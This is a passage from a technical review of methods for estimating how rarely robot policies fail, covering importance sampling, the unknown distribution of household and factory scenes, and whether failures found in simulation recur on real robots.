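| F-16, sensor errors | 1 in 15,000 | State-dependent | 50,000 | +6% ± 10% | ±55% |
| Oscillator, 200 parameters | 1 in 1,100 | Unrestricted Gaussians | 38,000 | −99.9% ± 0.0% | ±17% |
| Oscillator, 200 parameters | 1 in 1,100 | Restricted Gaussians | 30,000 | +0.4% ± 3.1% | ±19% |
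| F-16, sensor drift | 1 in 1,600 | Restricted Gaussians | 69,000 | −49% ± 62% | ±15% |

The first three rows come from Delecki and colleagues and the others from Kruse and colleagues. The state-dependent proposals clearly beat plain sampling in both of their rows, but in the last row plain sampling would have been far more accurate than the sophisticated method. The two F-16 problems use different disturbances and definitions of failure, so we can't conclude from them alone that state dependence explains the difference in results.

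A state-dependent proposal can also fail. An earlier version by Corso and colleagues, trained by reinforcement learning, worked well on the pendulum when it had more than one proposal. When Delecki and colleagues tried it on two aircraft systems, its estimates were 91% too low on average. Corso and colleagues also report that it fails when each step has many disturbance parameters, which is normal for a robot with 29 joints.

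### Failure regions that the proposal misses

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right. With a single proposal, the method of Corso and colleagues usually learned only one side, and its estimates were 51% too low. The spread over ten runs was only 2%, so a tester who checked the estimate by repeating it would have wrongly concluded that it was accurate.

The usual error estimate can't reveal a missed failure region because it is calculated from the same draws. Suppose the robot in the one-dimensional example also fails when $u < -4$, which doubles the true probability. A proposal centred at 4 will essentially never produce such a draw, so after 450 draws the tester still gets about 0.000032, with an apparent error of 10%. The estimate is still right on average, but only because of draws that occur less than once in a thousand trillion attempts and have weights of over 20 billion.

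Using several proposals can solve the problem. With one centred at 4 and one at −4, 450 draws are again enough. The weight of a draw is then $p(x)$ divided by the average density of all the proposals. In the program of Corso and colleagues, each draw helps to train only the proposal most likely to have produced it, so the proposals specialise. With two proposals, the pendulum estimate was only 4% too low on average. But the tester has to guess how many proposals to use, and a humanoid can fall in many more than two ways. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of proposals step by step and reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, though for numerical examples, not robots.

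Another remedy is to make the proposal wider. In a two-parameter problem with three failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that a proposal with thin tails missed the third region and underestimated the probability. The paper's method uses heavy tails, which produce distant draws more often. Finding distant regions this way is much easier with two parameters than with 200, where a region could lie in far more directions.

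Defensive sampling takes some of the draws from the nominal distribution. If a share $\alpha$ comes from the learned proposal $s$ and the rest from $p$, then

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x)} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha},$$

so no weight can exceed 2 if half the draws are nominal. This prevents enormous weights, but it doesn't find the missing region. Of the 450 draws, about 225 would be nominal, and the chance that any of them falls below −4 is 0.7%. If one did, it would raise the estimate to about 70 times the true value. Corso and colleagues found that defensive sampling didn't improve their estimates, probably because the nominal draws never produced a failure.

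Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use bounded weights to prove an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence even if the proposal has missed a region. In their test on a simulated quadrotor, the limit was 1.38% after a million rollouts, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling and a true value of about 1.37%. The guarantee requires many rollouts when failures are rare. With half the draws taken from the nominal distribution and 95% confidence, the limit can't fall below 1 in 10,000 before about 170,000 rollouts, whereas 30,000 plain rollouts without a failure would be enough.

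It therefore seems sensible to look for varied failures first, for instance with quality-diversity search, and then start one proposal at each kind found. The tester can also try the procedure on a milder failure, such as a lean of 20° instead of a fall, that is common enough to estimate by plain sampling. A large disagreement between the two estimates would show that the proposals had missed some failures, although agreement would not prove that they had found them all.

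### Estimates for robot policies

Nearly all these results concern pendulums, oscillators and aircraft. In robotics, *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) was an early use of importance sampling to estimate how likely a robot is to hit an obstacle on a planned path. Janson and colleagues could design a good proposal distribution by hand because their robot had linear dynamics and Gaussian noise. Those conditions don't hold for a learned policy operating in a kitchen.

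In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict failure and used it to choose test conditions for a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot. At each step, the program places a bump or dip of up to 10 cm near the robot, choosing from 10,000 combinations of position, width and height. Falls, hard collisions, getting stuck and running out of time count as failures. They estimated a failure probability of 0.0358%, or about 1 in 2,800, from 119,990 weighted rollouts.

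At least 681 of these rollouts failed, whereas plain sampling would have produced about 43 failures. But the accuracy of the estimate also depends on how the failures are weighted, and some may count far more than others. The proposal includes a 1% share of uniform choices, which limits the weight of a single step to 100, but the product of the weights over three steps could reach a million. The same network was also used to choose training data for an improved policy and to help control it. If the network wrongly predicts that some terrain is safe, the robot may handle that terrain badly and the test will rarely include it.

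He and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a banana on a plate. Using importance sampling with 50 trials, they estimate a failure probability of 11.15%, with a 95% interval from 6.22% to 16.72%. This interval is 10.5 percentage points wide, compared with about 17 for 50 trials without importance sampling. However, the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was only about 12, and the interval may be too narrow. A failure rate of 11% is also not rare, and the test varied only the positions of the banana and the plate.

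Other work on manipulation addresses related questions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated rollouts with a few tests run both in simulation and on hardware. This reduced the number of hardware trials by 20 to 25% for a diffusion policy and π0, but the method estimates average performance, not rare failures. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) studies a policy that passes a box between two arms. It calculates how the policy's safety depends on uncertain properties of its surroundings, but does not claim to guarantee that the policy is safe.

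In 2025 and 2026, no one seems to have published an estimate of a humanoid policy's rare failure probability using importance sampling or subset simulation. Computing time is probably not the reason, because at the speeds assumed above, plain sampling could measure a fall rate of 1 in 10,000 in under an hour and a half, once someone had specified how often and how hard a humanoid is pushed.

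## The missing distribution of ordinary household and factory scenes

The numerator of every importance weight is $p(x)$, which nobody has measured for a household robot. Studies of estimation methods usually assume a distribution instead. Dietrich and colleagues, for example, made every starting state in a car-braking test equally likely. This assumption is fine for testing a method, but it doesn't show how often real cars are in each state.

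### How much the mix of scenes matters

Suppose a robot fails in 0.1% of clear scenes, 2% of cluttered scenes and 20% of scenes with reflective surfaces, and the tester knows all three rates exactly. The overall failure probability still depends on the mix:

| Clear / cluttered / reflective | Contribution of each (percentage points) | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90 / 9 / 1 | 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.20 | 0.47% |
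| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.06 + 0.60 + 2.00 | 2.66% |

At ten jobs a day, the first mix gives one failure every three weeks and the second gives one every four days. Both mixes sound reasonable, and more rollouts can't show which is right. Reflective scenes are the rarest condition but matter most, making up 1% of the first mix and causing 43% of its failures.

Benchmark averages also depend on how many tasks of each kind the designers include. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) reports that GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 43.0% of attempts at 18 single-skill tasks, 9.6% at 16 multi-step tasks from its training data and 4.4% at 16 new multi-step tasks. The average across all 50 tasks was 20.0%. If 80% of an owner's requests were for single-skill tasks and 10% were for each kind of multi-step task, the robot would succeed about 36% of the time at these rates.

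Homes differ too. In *HomeLoop* (2026), the language model Gemma controlled a robot in ten simulated homes and passed between 24% and 53% of the tasks, depending on the home. Each home had only 15 to 19 tasks, so chance could explain this spread. But the office was dark in two of the homes, and the perception system discarded a mug because the image was too dim. The average pass rate therefore depends partly on how many dark offices the designers included.

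### Where the distribution could come from

The most convenient source of ordinary scenes is the policy's training data. *RDT2* (2026) describes about 10,000 hours of recordings from more than 100 homes. Many come from private homes through paid crowdsourcing, but others come from showrooms, mock-up apartments and nursing homes. For anything that varies from home to home, the number of homes matters more than the number of hours. If one home in 200 has a mirrored wall behind the sink, a random sample of 100 homes has a 61% chance of containing none. With 500 homes, the chance falls to 8%. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the company Sunday trained its household robot Memo on about 10 million episodes from more than 500 homes.

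These homes are not a random sample, though. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the robot maker Figure pays people to film themselves doing chores. People who volunteer may have unusual homes, and they may tidy up before filming. Training data also tend to make the estimate too low, because they give the most weight to the scenes the policy has practised most.

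Procedural generators build scenes from rules and random numbers, and their probabilities are written in the program, so a tester can calculate $p(x)$. But the designers mostly chose those probabilities by judgement. In *ProcTHOR*, Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022) generate houses from 16 hand-written room plans. They assigned each plan a sampling weight and rated how likely each type of object is to appear in each type of room on a scale from 0 to 3. The views and daylight outside the windows come from photographs taken in Seattle and San Francisco, of which 16 show midday, five the golden hour and one the blue hour. The ceiling heights are meant to match a typical American apartment, but the published formula gives an average of 3.3 m, which seems high.

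Deitke and colleagues note that older collections lean towards single rooms or large houses, so changing the collection would change the estimate. Filters can add further bias. *RoboHome* (2026) removes generated homes with blocked doors. This makes sense if a file error caused the blockage, but objects such as laundry baskets also block doors in real homes.

RoboCasa365 is closer to real homes because it copies 50 kitchen layouts from homes for sale on the property website Zillow. It combines each layout with 50 styles to make 2,500 kitchens. However, sellers often tidy their homes before taking photographs, and homes for sale are not typical of rented ones. Pairing every layout with every style also removes any link between the two, so a tiny kitchen is as likely as a huge one to have expensive fittings.

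RoboCasa's designers used language models to propose most of its tasks. The original *RoboCasa* (2024) says that its tasks should "reflect the ecological statistics of real-world household activities", but its designers got the list of activities by asking GPT-4. A model can list making toast and defrosting food as common activities without data on how often people do either.

Language models that furnish whole rooms have the same problem. SceneSmith's rooms contained 71 objects on average, but only 54 when Pfaff and colleagues removed the critic agent. People judged the rooms made with the critic more realistic in 51.8% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. So the amount of clutter depended on a design choice, and we can't tell from those judgements which amount is right. Comparing the object counts with those of real rooms would be a better check.

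Surveys can measure what people want or do. For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 people in the United States to rate activities by how much they wanted a robot to do them. Scrubbing the bathroom floor came out near the top and playing games near the bottom. These ratings don't measure how often an activity comes up, and someone may badly want help with a job that comes up twice a year. *Why Automate This?* (2025) compares the ratings with the American Time Use Survey, which has recorded how people spend their days since 2003. That survey could help estimate how often people do laundry, but not how often a sock lies under the bed or which loads they would give to a robot.

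*Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) contains 1,589 scans, mostly of home interiors, from a project that visited 443 homes. Before each scan, the operators turn on the lights and keep them constant, switch off screens or set them to a still image, send people and pets out, and cover windows and other transparent surfaces where possible. This makes the scans cleaner but removes many of the conditions that cause robots to fail. Kitchen scans are also often poor, with about 82% receiving the lowest grade the project releases, which covers partial scans and other defects, compared with 32% of all scans. Other collections are even narrower, such as *Splat2Act* (2026), whose 101 spaces all come from one university campus.

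Logs from working robots would be the best source because they record what owners actually request. But the first owners are not typical. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Sunday planned to choose 50 households from those that applied to test Memo. Sunday says that Memo has worked in customers' homes since autumn 2026, but that its training data come from the company's own collectors. Privacy may also limit what companies can record or publish about customers' kitchens. Neither Sunday nor Figure seems to have published how often each kind of scene or request occurs.

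### Factories can measure it, until the product changes

A factory cell is a fenced work area where a robot repeats a few tasks, and cameras there can record every part that arrives. If one part arrives every ten seconds, a condition that affects one part in 10,000 will appear about six times a week. A household robot that does ten jobs a day would encounter a condition that affects one job in 10,000 about once every three years.

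The list of variables is shorter too. For a pick-and-place job, Kim used only eight, spread evenly over their ranges, and a factory could instead weight them using its own records. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) generates industrial test scenes from a given task and workplace. The task and workplace determine which scenes are possible, but estimating how common each one is still requires a log.

A factory's log of ordinary scenes can go out of date overnight. If the factory switches from matt boxes to shiny ones, the old log will contain no shiny boxes, and reweighting its entries cannot give shiny boxes a nonzero probability. Records of the lighting and the conveyor may remain useful, but the engineers have to measure the new boxes' properties.

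### Missing variables and changing homes

Even a perfect survey would cover only the variables someone thought to record. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) warns that designers may not be able to anticipate some of the conditions a robot will meet, and that even tiny changes can put a policy in situations it doesn't handle reliably.

Suppose the tester measured the 2% failure rate for cluttered scenes on dry counters. If one counter in ten is wet and the robot fails on 30% of wet ones, the true rate is $0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 4.8\%$. The estimate would be too low even if the share of cluttered scenes were right.

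The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much a log is missing. If 30 of 1,000 logged jobs involve a kind of object that appears only once in the log, about 3% of future jobs will involve a kind that the log doesn't contain. The estimate doesn't predict whether the robot will fail with the new objects, and it doesn't account for properties that the log never records, such as whether the counter is wet.

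The other difficulty is that people change their behavior in response to the robot. An owner whose robot keeps missing cups on a glossy tray may buy a wooden tray, clear the counter first or stop asking the robot to pick up cups. If this moves a home from the 60/30/10 mix to the 90/9/1 mix, the failure rate falls from 2.66% to 0.47% without any change to the policy. An owner who trusts the robot may also give it harder jobs or leave more mess, which can raise the failure rate.

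The distribution therefore depends on the policy, so we should write $p_\pi(x)$ instead of $p(x)$. Logs collected with an old policy may underestimate how often a better one will face difficult jobs, because owners had stopped requesting those jobs. No published study seems to have measured the size of this effect for household robots.

### What testers can claim without it

Several kinds of result need less information about $p$. The table shows what each would let a tester say in the example:

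| Method | What it needs | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for each condition | Enough rollouts in every condition | "The robot fails in 2% of cluttered scenes like those tested." |
| Worst case over many mixes | Limits on how common the hard scenes are | "It fails in at most 2.66% of jobs if at most 30% of scenes are cluttered and 10% reflective." |
| Real trials | A random sample of homes and jobs | "With 95% confidence, it fails in less than a stated share of such jobs." |
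| Reweighting | Logs from homes with the robot | "In the homes logged last month, we estimate that it fails in 2.66% of jobs." |

Rates for each condition are the easiest to obtain. *RoboPRO* (2026) measures success separately at each level of clutter, with and without changes to the images, objects or wording. It also records whether the robot displaced other objects or touched the furniture. RoboART predicts a rate for each condition from only a sample of ordinary scenes. A buyer can combine such rates with an estimate of how often each condition occurs in their home, as in the first table. However, "cluttered" can mean three mugs or thirty, so each rate still depends on how the tester chose scenes within the condition.

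For a worst-case bound, the tester specifies a family $\mathcal{P}$ of possible mixes and calculates the highest failure probability in it:

$$P_{\max} = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_k p_k f_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of condition $k$ and $f_k$ is its failure rate. If the family allows every mix, the answer is 20%, which is the rate in a home where every scene is reflective. A tester might instead assume that the 90/9/1 mix is roughly right and that no condition is more than three times as common as it states. The worst mix is then 70/27/3, with a failure probability of 1.21%. But if the true mix is 60/30/10, reflective scenes are ten times as common as assumed, and the real rate is more than twice the supposed worst case. The bound is only as good as the evidence for the limits.

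Real trials don't require a formula for $p$, because a tester who picks homes and jobs at random is already sampling from it. Dietrich and colleagues give the exact binomial method for turning a count of failures into an upper limit on the failure rate. For example, three failures in 300 independent trials give an estimated rate of 1% and a 95% upper limit of about 2.6%.

Trials in the same home or on the same task are not independent. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 81.0 to 85.6% for GPT-6.1-Sol's success rate over 1,000 episodes. Treating the tasks themselves as a random sample widened the interval to 77.5 to 89.0%, about as wide as 160 independent episodes would give.

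If a robot passes a test in all 30 randomly chosen homes, the tester can be 95% confident only that it would fail in fewer than about 10% of homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. This is useful evidence about new homes, but it can't give a failure rate for household work in general, because Figure chose the three tasks, which were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds.

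Once logs exist, the tester can reuse old rollouts by estimating $p(x)$ from the logs and recalculating the weights, provided each scene was saved with its $q(x)$. Suppose 10,000 rollouts followed the 90/9/1 mix and the logs then show 60/30/10. Only 100 rollouts had reflective scenes, so the new estimate of 2.66% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. With equal numbers of rollouts in the three conditions, the standard error would have been about 0.1 points. A tester who doesn't know the mix should therefore test the rare conditions far more often than they probably occur. The main drawback of reweighting is that customers must use the robot before anyone can estimate how often it fails in their settings.

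### Whether finding failures is enough

Some developers may decide that they don't need $p$, because falsification works without it. Engineers can fix the failures they find and search again until the search finds none. They don't have to argue about how many homes have glossy trays, and they can't be misled by a low failure probability based on a bad guess at $p$. This argument is strong when the harm is severe. If a robot pours boiling water on a child in some scene, its developer should fix the problem without first asking how common the scene is.

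Current policies have far more failures than engineers can repair, so someone has to decide what to fix first. Treating all failures as equally urgent is also a guess about $p$, probably a poor one. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) combine the probability of a harmful contact with its severity to plan a household robot's movements. The same rule makes sense for repairs, so preventing a rare scald can take priority over stopping the robot from dropping a sponge every week.

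Repairing a policy's failures in some scenes can also make it worse in others. Retraining GR00T N1.6 on Q-DIG's strange wordings lowered its score on ordinary ones by 12 points, so the retraining is a net gain only if more than about 36% of an owner's instructions are strange. Falsification can't show how common strange instructions are or whether the robot is reliable enough to sell.

Ranking failures takes much less information than estimating their total probability. Suppose a developer knows only that 9 to 30% of scenes are cluttered and 1 to 10% are reflective. Clear scenes then add at most 0.09 percentage points to the failure probability, while cluttered and reflective scenes each add at least 0.18, so the developer can fix failures in clear scenes last unless they are dangerous. To choose between cluttered and reflective scenes, the developer needs a better estimate of how common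 reflective scenes are, but photographs of one work surface in each of a hundred randomly chosen homes would probably be enough to tell 1% from 10%.

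## Whether failures found in simulation happen on real robots

Ranking failures by how common their scenes are helps an engineer only if the failures also happen on real robots. Simulators approximate how objects touch, slide and reflect light, so a simulated arm may drop a cup that a real arm would hold.

### What counts as reproducing a failure

A simulated failure reproduces if a tester rebuilds the same scenario physically and the real robot succeeds there less often than in the unchanged scene, by an amount fixed in advance:

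$$S_{\text{real}}(x_0) - S_{\text{real}}(x) \ge \Delta.$$

Here $x$ is the scenario that failed in simulation, $x_0$ is the unchanged scenario, $S_{\text{real}}$ is the real robot's success rate, and $\Delta$ is the required drop.

The comparison with $x_0$ is necessary because some policies fail most of the time anyway. In *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026), π0.5 succeeded in only 8 of 45 trials on a cheap real arm. Almost any failure found for that policy in simulation would seem to reproduce on the first real trial.

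The number of trials needed depends on $\Delta$. For an 80% chance of confirming a drop from 90% to 40%, a tester needs roughly 10 trials in each scene. A drop to 60% takes about 30, which is how many *MANIGUARD* (2026) ran per condition, both in simulation and on hardware. A drop to 70% takes about 60.

### Why matching averages are not enough

Most comparisons of simulators with real robots test whether policies that score higher in simulation also score higher in reality. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the real and simulated scores lie on a rising straight line. Ranawaka and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.911 for SimFoundry over seven tasks, with three to five policies per task and 25 rollouts per policy.

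Other recent systems do about as well. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897, with a person using an overlay on the live camera image to place real objects in their simulated positions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks, with slightly higher scores in its learned simulator than in reality. *GSWorld* (2025) reports a strong correlation, but its simulated success rates are 6 to 20 percentage points below the real ones.

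A simulator can be badly wrong about how often a policy fails even when its success rates correlate strongly with real ones. In SimFoundry's dish-stacking task, the correlation was 0.883, but π0 succeeded in every real rollout and in only 34% of simulated ones. A search in that simulation would find plenty of failures for π0, few or none of which would happen on the real robot. The correlation is also weak evidence because it comes from only three policies. Three pairs of unrelated scores would reach 0.883 about one time in six.

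Even if a simulator predicts average failure rates correctly, it may not predict which scenes a policy fails in. Suppose three policies fail in 10, 20 and 40 of 100 scenes, both in simulation and in reality. The simulated and real failure rates correlate perfectly, but the real failures could all occur in different scenes from the simulated ones. Ranawaka and colleagues couldn't have detected this, because they deliberately matched only the range of object positions, not the exact positions.

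Hickok did match them. He rebuilt 45 simulated layouts on a real table by projecting the simulated objects' outlines into the overhead camera's view. He then ran each policy once per layout in simulation and once on the arm. The simulator ranked the five policies exactly as the real arm did, with a correlation of 0.90, although it overestimated their success by 9 to 31 points. The totals imply the following outcomes for the 225 pairs:

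| | Failed on the real arm | Succeeded on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 89 | 10 |
| Succeeded in simulation | 57 | 69 |

Of the 99 simulated failures, 90% also failed on the real arm. But 65% of all the real trials failed, and a weak policy tends to fail in both places whatever the layout. If the layout had made no difference, about 72 of the 99 would still have failed on the arm. The simulator did help predict which layouts would fail on the arm, but much less than it would seem from the 90% alone. The layouts also came from a benchmark rather than a search, which makes a large difference.

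### How a search collects false failures

If a real robot would fail in 1% of 10,000 simulated scenes, it would fail in 100. A simulator that reproduces 80% of those failures and wrongly shows a failure in 2% of the other 9,900 scenes would give the tester 80 real failures and 198 false ones, so only 29% of the reported failures would be real. The arithmetic is the same as for a failure oracle with false alarms, but a better oracle wouldn't remove these false failures, because the robot did fail in the simulation.

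This simulator would look very good on average, with a success rate of 97.2% instead of 99%. But its errors make up most of the listed failures.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of a simulator error being counted as a policy failure in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots. A policy called LingBot-VA puts a can in a basket and lets go. The physics engine, PhysX, then calculates that the can overlaps the basket's thin wall by about 2 cm, although the two are not touching. It removes the overlap in a single time step by pushing the can away. In one rollout the can shot out at 22 m/s, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

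On five tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included such an ejection. Zhou and colleagues replayed the same robot movements but made the engine separate the objects more slowly, and 21 of the 40 succeeded. They traced the error to a fixed threshold in the collision detection. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts on these tasks, compared with 89 before.

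Leaving out the rollouts affected by ejections raises LingBot-VA's success rate over all 50 RoboTwin tasks only from 90.8% to 93.0%. But 52 of its 190 failures (27%) included an ejection, so an engineer working through the failures would spend much of the time on a bug in PhysX.

An optimiser would probably make this worse. Suppose it scores each rollout by how far from the basket the can ends up. A real mistake might leave the can 5 cm outside, but when Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions inside the basket, with no robot present, the physics engine threw it out from 91% of them, to a median distance of 1.55 m. The ejections would therefore get the worst scores, and a method such as CMA-ES would sample more scenes like the ones that produced them. It could return 200 ejections and none of the 80 real failures, whereas random sampling would at least return both kinds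 in proportion to how often they occur.

If the simulator is only slightly wrong everywhere, a scene with a terrible simulated score is probably bad in reality too, and searching harder raises the share of failures that are real. Rare, large errors do more harm because a search for the worst score is very good at finding them.

One easy check is to rerun each failure in a second physics engine and keep only those that happen in both. In MuJoCo, which removes overlaps more gradually, the can flew out from only 5% of the same positions. If a second simulator had the same error rates as the one in the example but made its mistakes independently, this check would keep 64 of the 80 real failures and about 4 of the 198 false ones, so 94% of the remaining list would be real. In practice, both simulators may use the same object shapes and robot model, in which case they will share some mistakes.

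### Printed objects that make robots fail

The best evidence that a search can find real manipulation failures comes from *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025). Goel, Wang and colleagues searched for small changes to an object's shape that make a policy fail, then printed some of the shapes in plastic.

The program stores an object's surface as a mesh of triangles. It moves a few corners of the mesh, called handle points, and holds others, called anchor points, in place. The rest of the surface has to follow smoothly. To achieve this, the program gives each triangle a matrix that describes how it should stretch and turn. With $J$ standing for all these matrices, it finds the corner positions $V$ that minimise

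$$\|LV - \nabla^{\top} A J\|^2 + \lambda \|K_a V - T_a\|^2.$$

The first term is small when the triangles stretch and turn as $J$ specifies. $L$ and $\nabla^{\top}A$ are fixed matrices that depend on the original mesh. In the second term, $K_a$ selects the anchor points, $T_a$ contains their fixed positions and $\lambda$ sets how firmly the term holds the points there. The program then adjusts $J$ until the handle points reach their new positions.

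Either a person or GPT-4o can choose the handle points. GPT-4o is given four views of the object with 25 numbered points and suggests groups of points to move. It then picks the best group, judging by both whether similar objects exist in the real world and how likely the change is to cause the robot trouble. GPT-4o was less reliable on industrial parts such as USB plugs.

The search itself runs for ten rounds with ten shapes each:

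1. The program randomly shifts half of the handle points of each shape and deforms the mesh to match.
2. It runs the policy on every shape many times in parallel, with 64 attempts for grasping, 128 for insertion and 4,096 for opening a drawer.
3. It copies the shapes with the lowest scores into the next round.

One search takes between half an hour and four hours on a single graphics card. The table shows how much the worst shape lowered each policy's score, relative to the original shape. For drawers, the score is how far the drawer opened. The last column gives the limit on how far the handle points may move on average.

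| Task | GPT-4o's handle points | Hand-picked points | Small changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping 22 household objects | 76% | 63% | 58% |
| Opening a drawer | 62% | 99% | 45% |
| Inserting a plug, known positions | 67% | 74% | 61% |
| Inserting a plug, depth cameras | 78% | 72% | 43% |

These figures are somewhat too high, because each one is the worst of about 100 noisy measurements. If a policy grasps an object 60% of the time and changing the object's shape has no effect, the lowest of 100 scores from 64 attempts each will still be about 15 points too low, a relative drop of 25%. Luck can therefore explain only part of a 76% drop. The search also accounts for only part of the effect, since random changes to the handle points that GPT-4o chose lowered grasping success by 65%.

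New trials on printed objects don't have this problem. Goel and colleagues printed two versions of the plug and tested each 40 times on an xArm 6, starting from varied positions. They also printed one changed mustard bottle and one changed screwdriver, and a Franka arm tried to grasp each of them 20 times. The table shows the success rates on the real arms:

| Printed object | Trials per shape | Original shape | Changed shape | Changed shape after retraining |
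|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug, first version | 40 | 90% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Plug, second version | 40 | 90% | 55% | 82.5% |
| Mustard bottle | 20 | 80% | 30% | – |
| Screwdriver | 20 | 90% | 35% | – |

All four failures found in simulation also occurred on real robots, where success rates fell by at least 35 percentage points. The simulated success rates were also close to the real ones, with rates of 25% and 45% for the two plugs.

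For the last column, Goel and colleagues retrained the insertion policy in simulation once for each changed plug, including the original plug each time. They then ran the retrained policies on the real arm without further training. On the original plug, the two policies succeeded in 85% and 95% of real trials, and the differences from the earlier 90% could be due to chance. But in simulation, the policy retrained on the first changed plug fell from 96% to 87.5% on the original plug, so it seems a little generous to say that its performance on that plug was preserved.

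Shape may be the easiest property to reproduce, because a 3D printer can copy the simulated object. Goel and colleagues printed the simplified shapes that the simulator used for collisions, not the smoother originals. They warn that their simulator only approximates contact and friction, so results for other tasks and objects may not transfer as well. They also warn that their method doesn't explain why a shape causes a failure. Nobody built real versions of the drawers, and four shapes are too few to show how often failures found in simulation also happen on real robots. Even if the four were a random sample, the true rate could be as low as 47%.

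### Simulated near-collisions on a test track

The clearest earlier measurement of this kind comes from driving. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The search varied when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. A rollout failed if the car's centre, which is 2.1 m behind its front bumper, ever came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian.

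Fremont and colleagues scanned a test track to build a simulation and ran 1,294 scenarios in it, of which 2% failed. They then picked seven of the scenarios, including safe ones, and repeated them on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
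| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Scenarios that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 62.5% of runs on the track, compared with 7% for scenarios that were safe in simulation. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 62.5% comes from only two scenarios, each run four times. Both were unsafe in at least two of those runs, so both reproduced on the track.

This study is especially useful because the team tested safe scenarios as well as failures. Repeating only the failures would not have shown whether the simulator had predicted anything or whether the car handled hesitating pedestrians badly in general.

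Runs of the same scenario also varied a lot. In one scenario, the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. In another, the simulated car stayed 5.85 m away, but the real car once came within 1.94 m. Fremont and colleagues then fed the recorded timing of four track runs back into the simulator. The simulated and real paths still differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at the worst point, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4, so errors in the pedestrian's timing can't explain the gap.

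The real car hit the dummy once, after its software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The planning software probably caused four of the six unsafe runs by repeatedly switching between giving way and driving on.

### Other tests on real robots

Several manipulation studies have tested the same type of change on real robots as in simulation, but without recreating individual simulated scenes. Liu and colleagues, who studied how mirrors affect policies, ran four tasks on a real Franka arm, with five layouts and two attempts at each. They tested two policies, π0.5 and FastWAM. FastWAM's success rate fell from 60% without a mirror to 30% with an upright mirror and 10% on a mirrored tabletop. In block stacking, both policies succeeded in 80% of trials on the normal table and in none on the mirrored one. These results are good evidence that mirrors also cause failures on real robots,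 but they don't show whether a policy that fails in a particular simulated scene would fail in the same scene on a real robot.

One of Q-DIG's wordings and the attack on the quadruped also made real robots fail. RoboART's prediction about table height was correct on a real arm.

In nearly all these cases, the researchers chose which failures to try, and a failure that doesn't reproduce is less likely to be published. No study seems to have randomly sampled the failures from a search against a manipulation policy, rebuilt each one on a real robot, and reported the share that reproduced. Until someone does this, the 29% in the example above is as believable as the four out of four for the printed shapes.

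### What is hard to rebuild

Simulated positions are fairly easy to copy in the real world with an overlay or projected outlines. Experimenters can also keep the cameras and light constant. Over Hickok's 225 real trials, the camera moved by at most 2.6 pixels and the brightness changed by at most 7%. But constant light can still differ from the simulated light, and Hickok's real room looked different from the simulated one.

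Friction is hard to reproduce on a real robot. A tester can set the friction coefficient to exactly 0.43 in a simulator, but on a real table they have to find a material with roughly that value, and dust or moisture can change it between trials. A search often ends close to the boundary between success and failure, where a small error in friction can change the outcome.

Timing was hard to control even on a professional test track. The platform that pulled the pedestrian dummy couldn't start automatically when the car reached a given distance, so Fremont and colleagues had to redefine the scenario around a delay, and a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. They also left out a second group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian starts late, because the equipment made these hard to produce. Setup took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes.

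*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* points out that a diffusion policy may also start from different random numbers in simulation and on the robot, which adds to the mismatch between the two runs. Repeating both runs several times and comparing success rates can address this, but it multiplies the work on the real robot.

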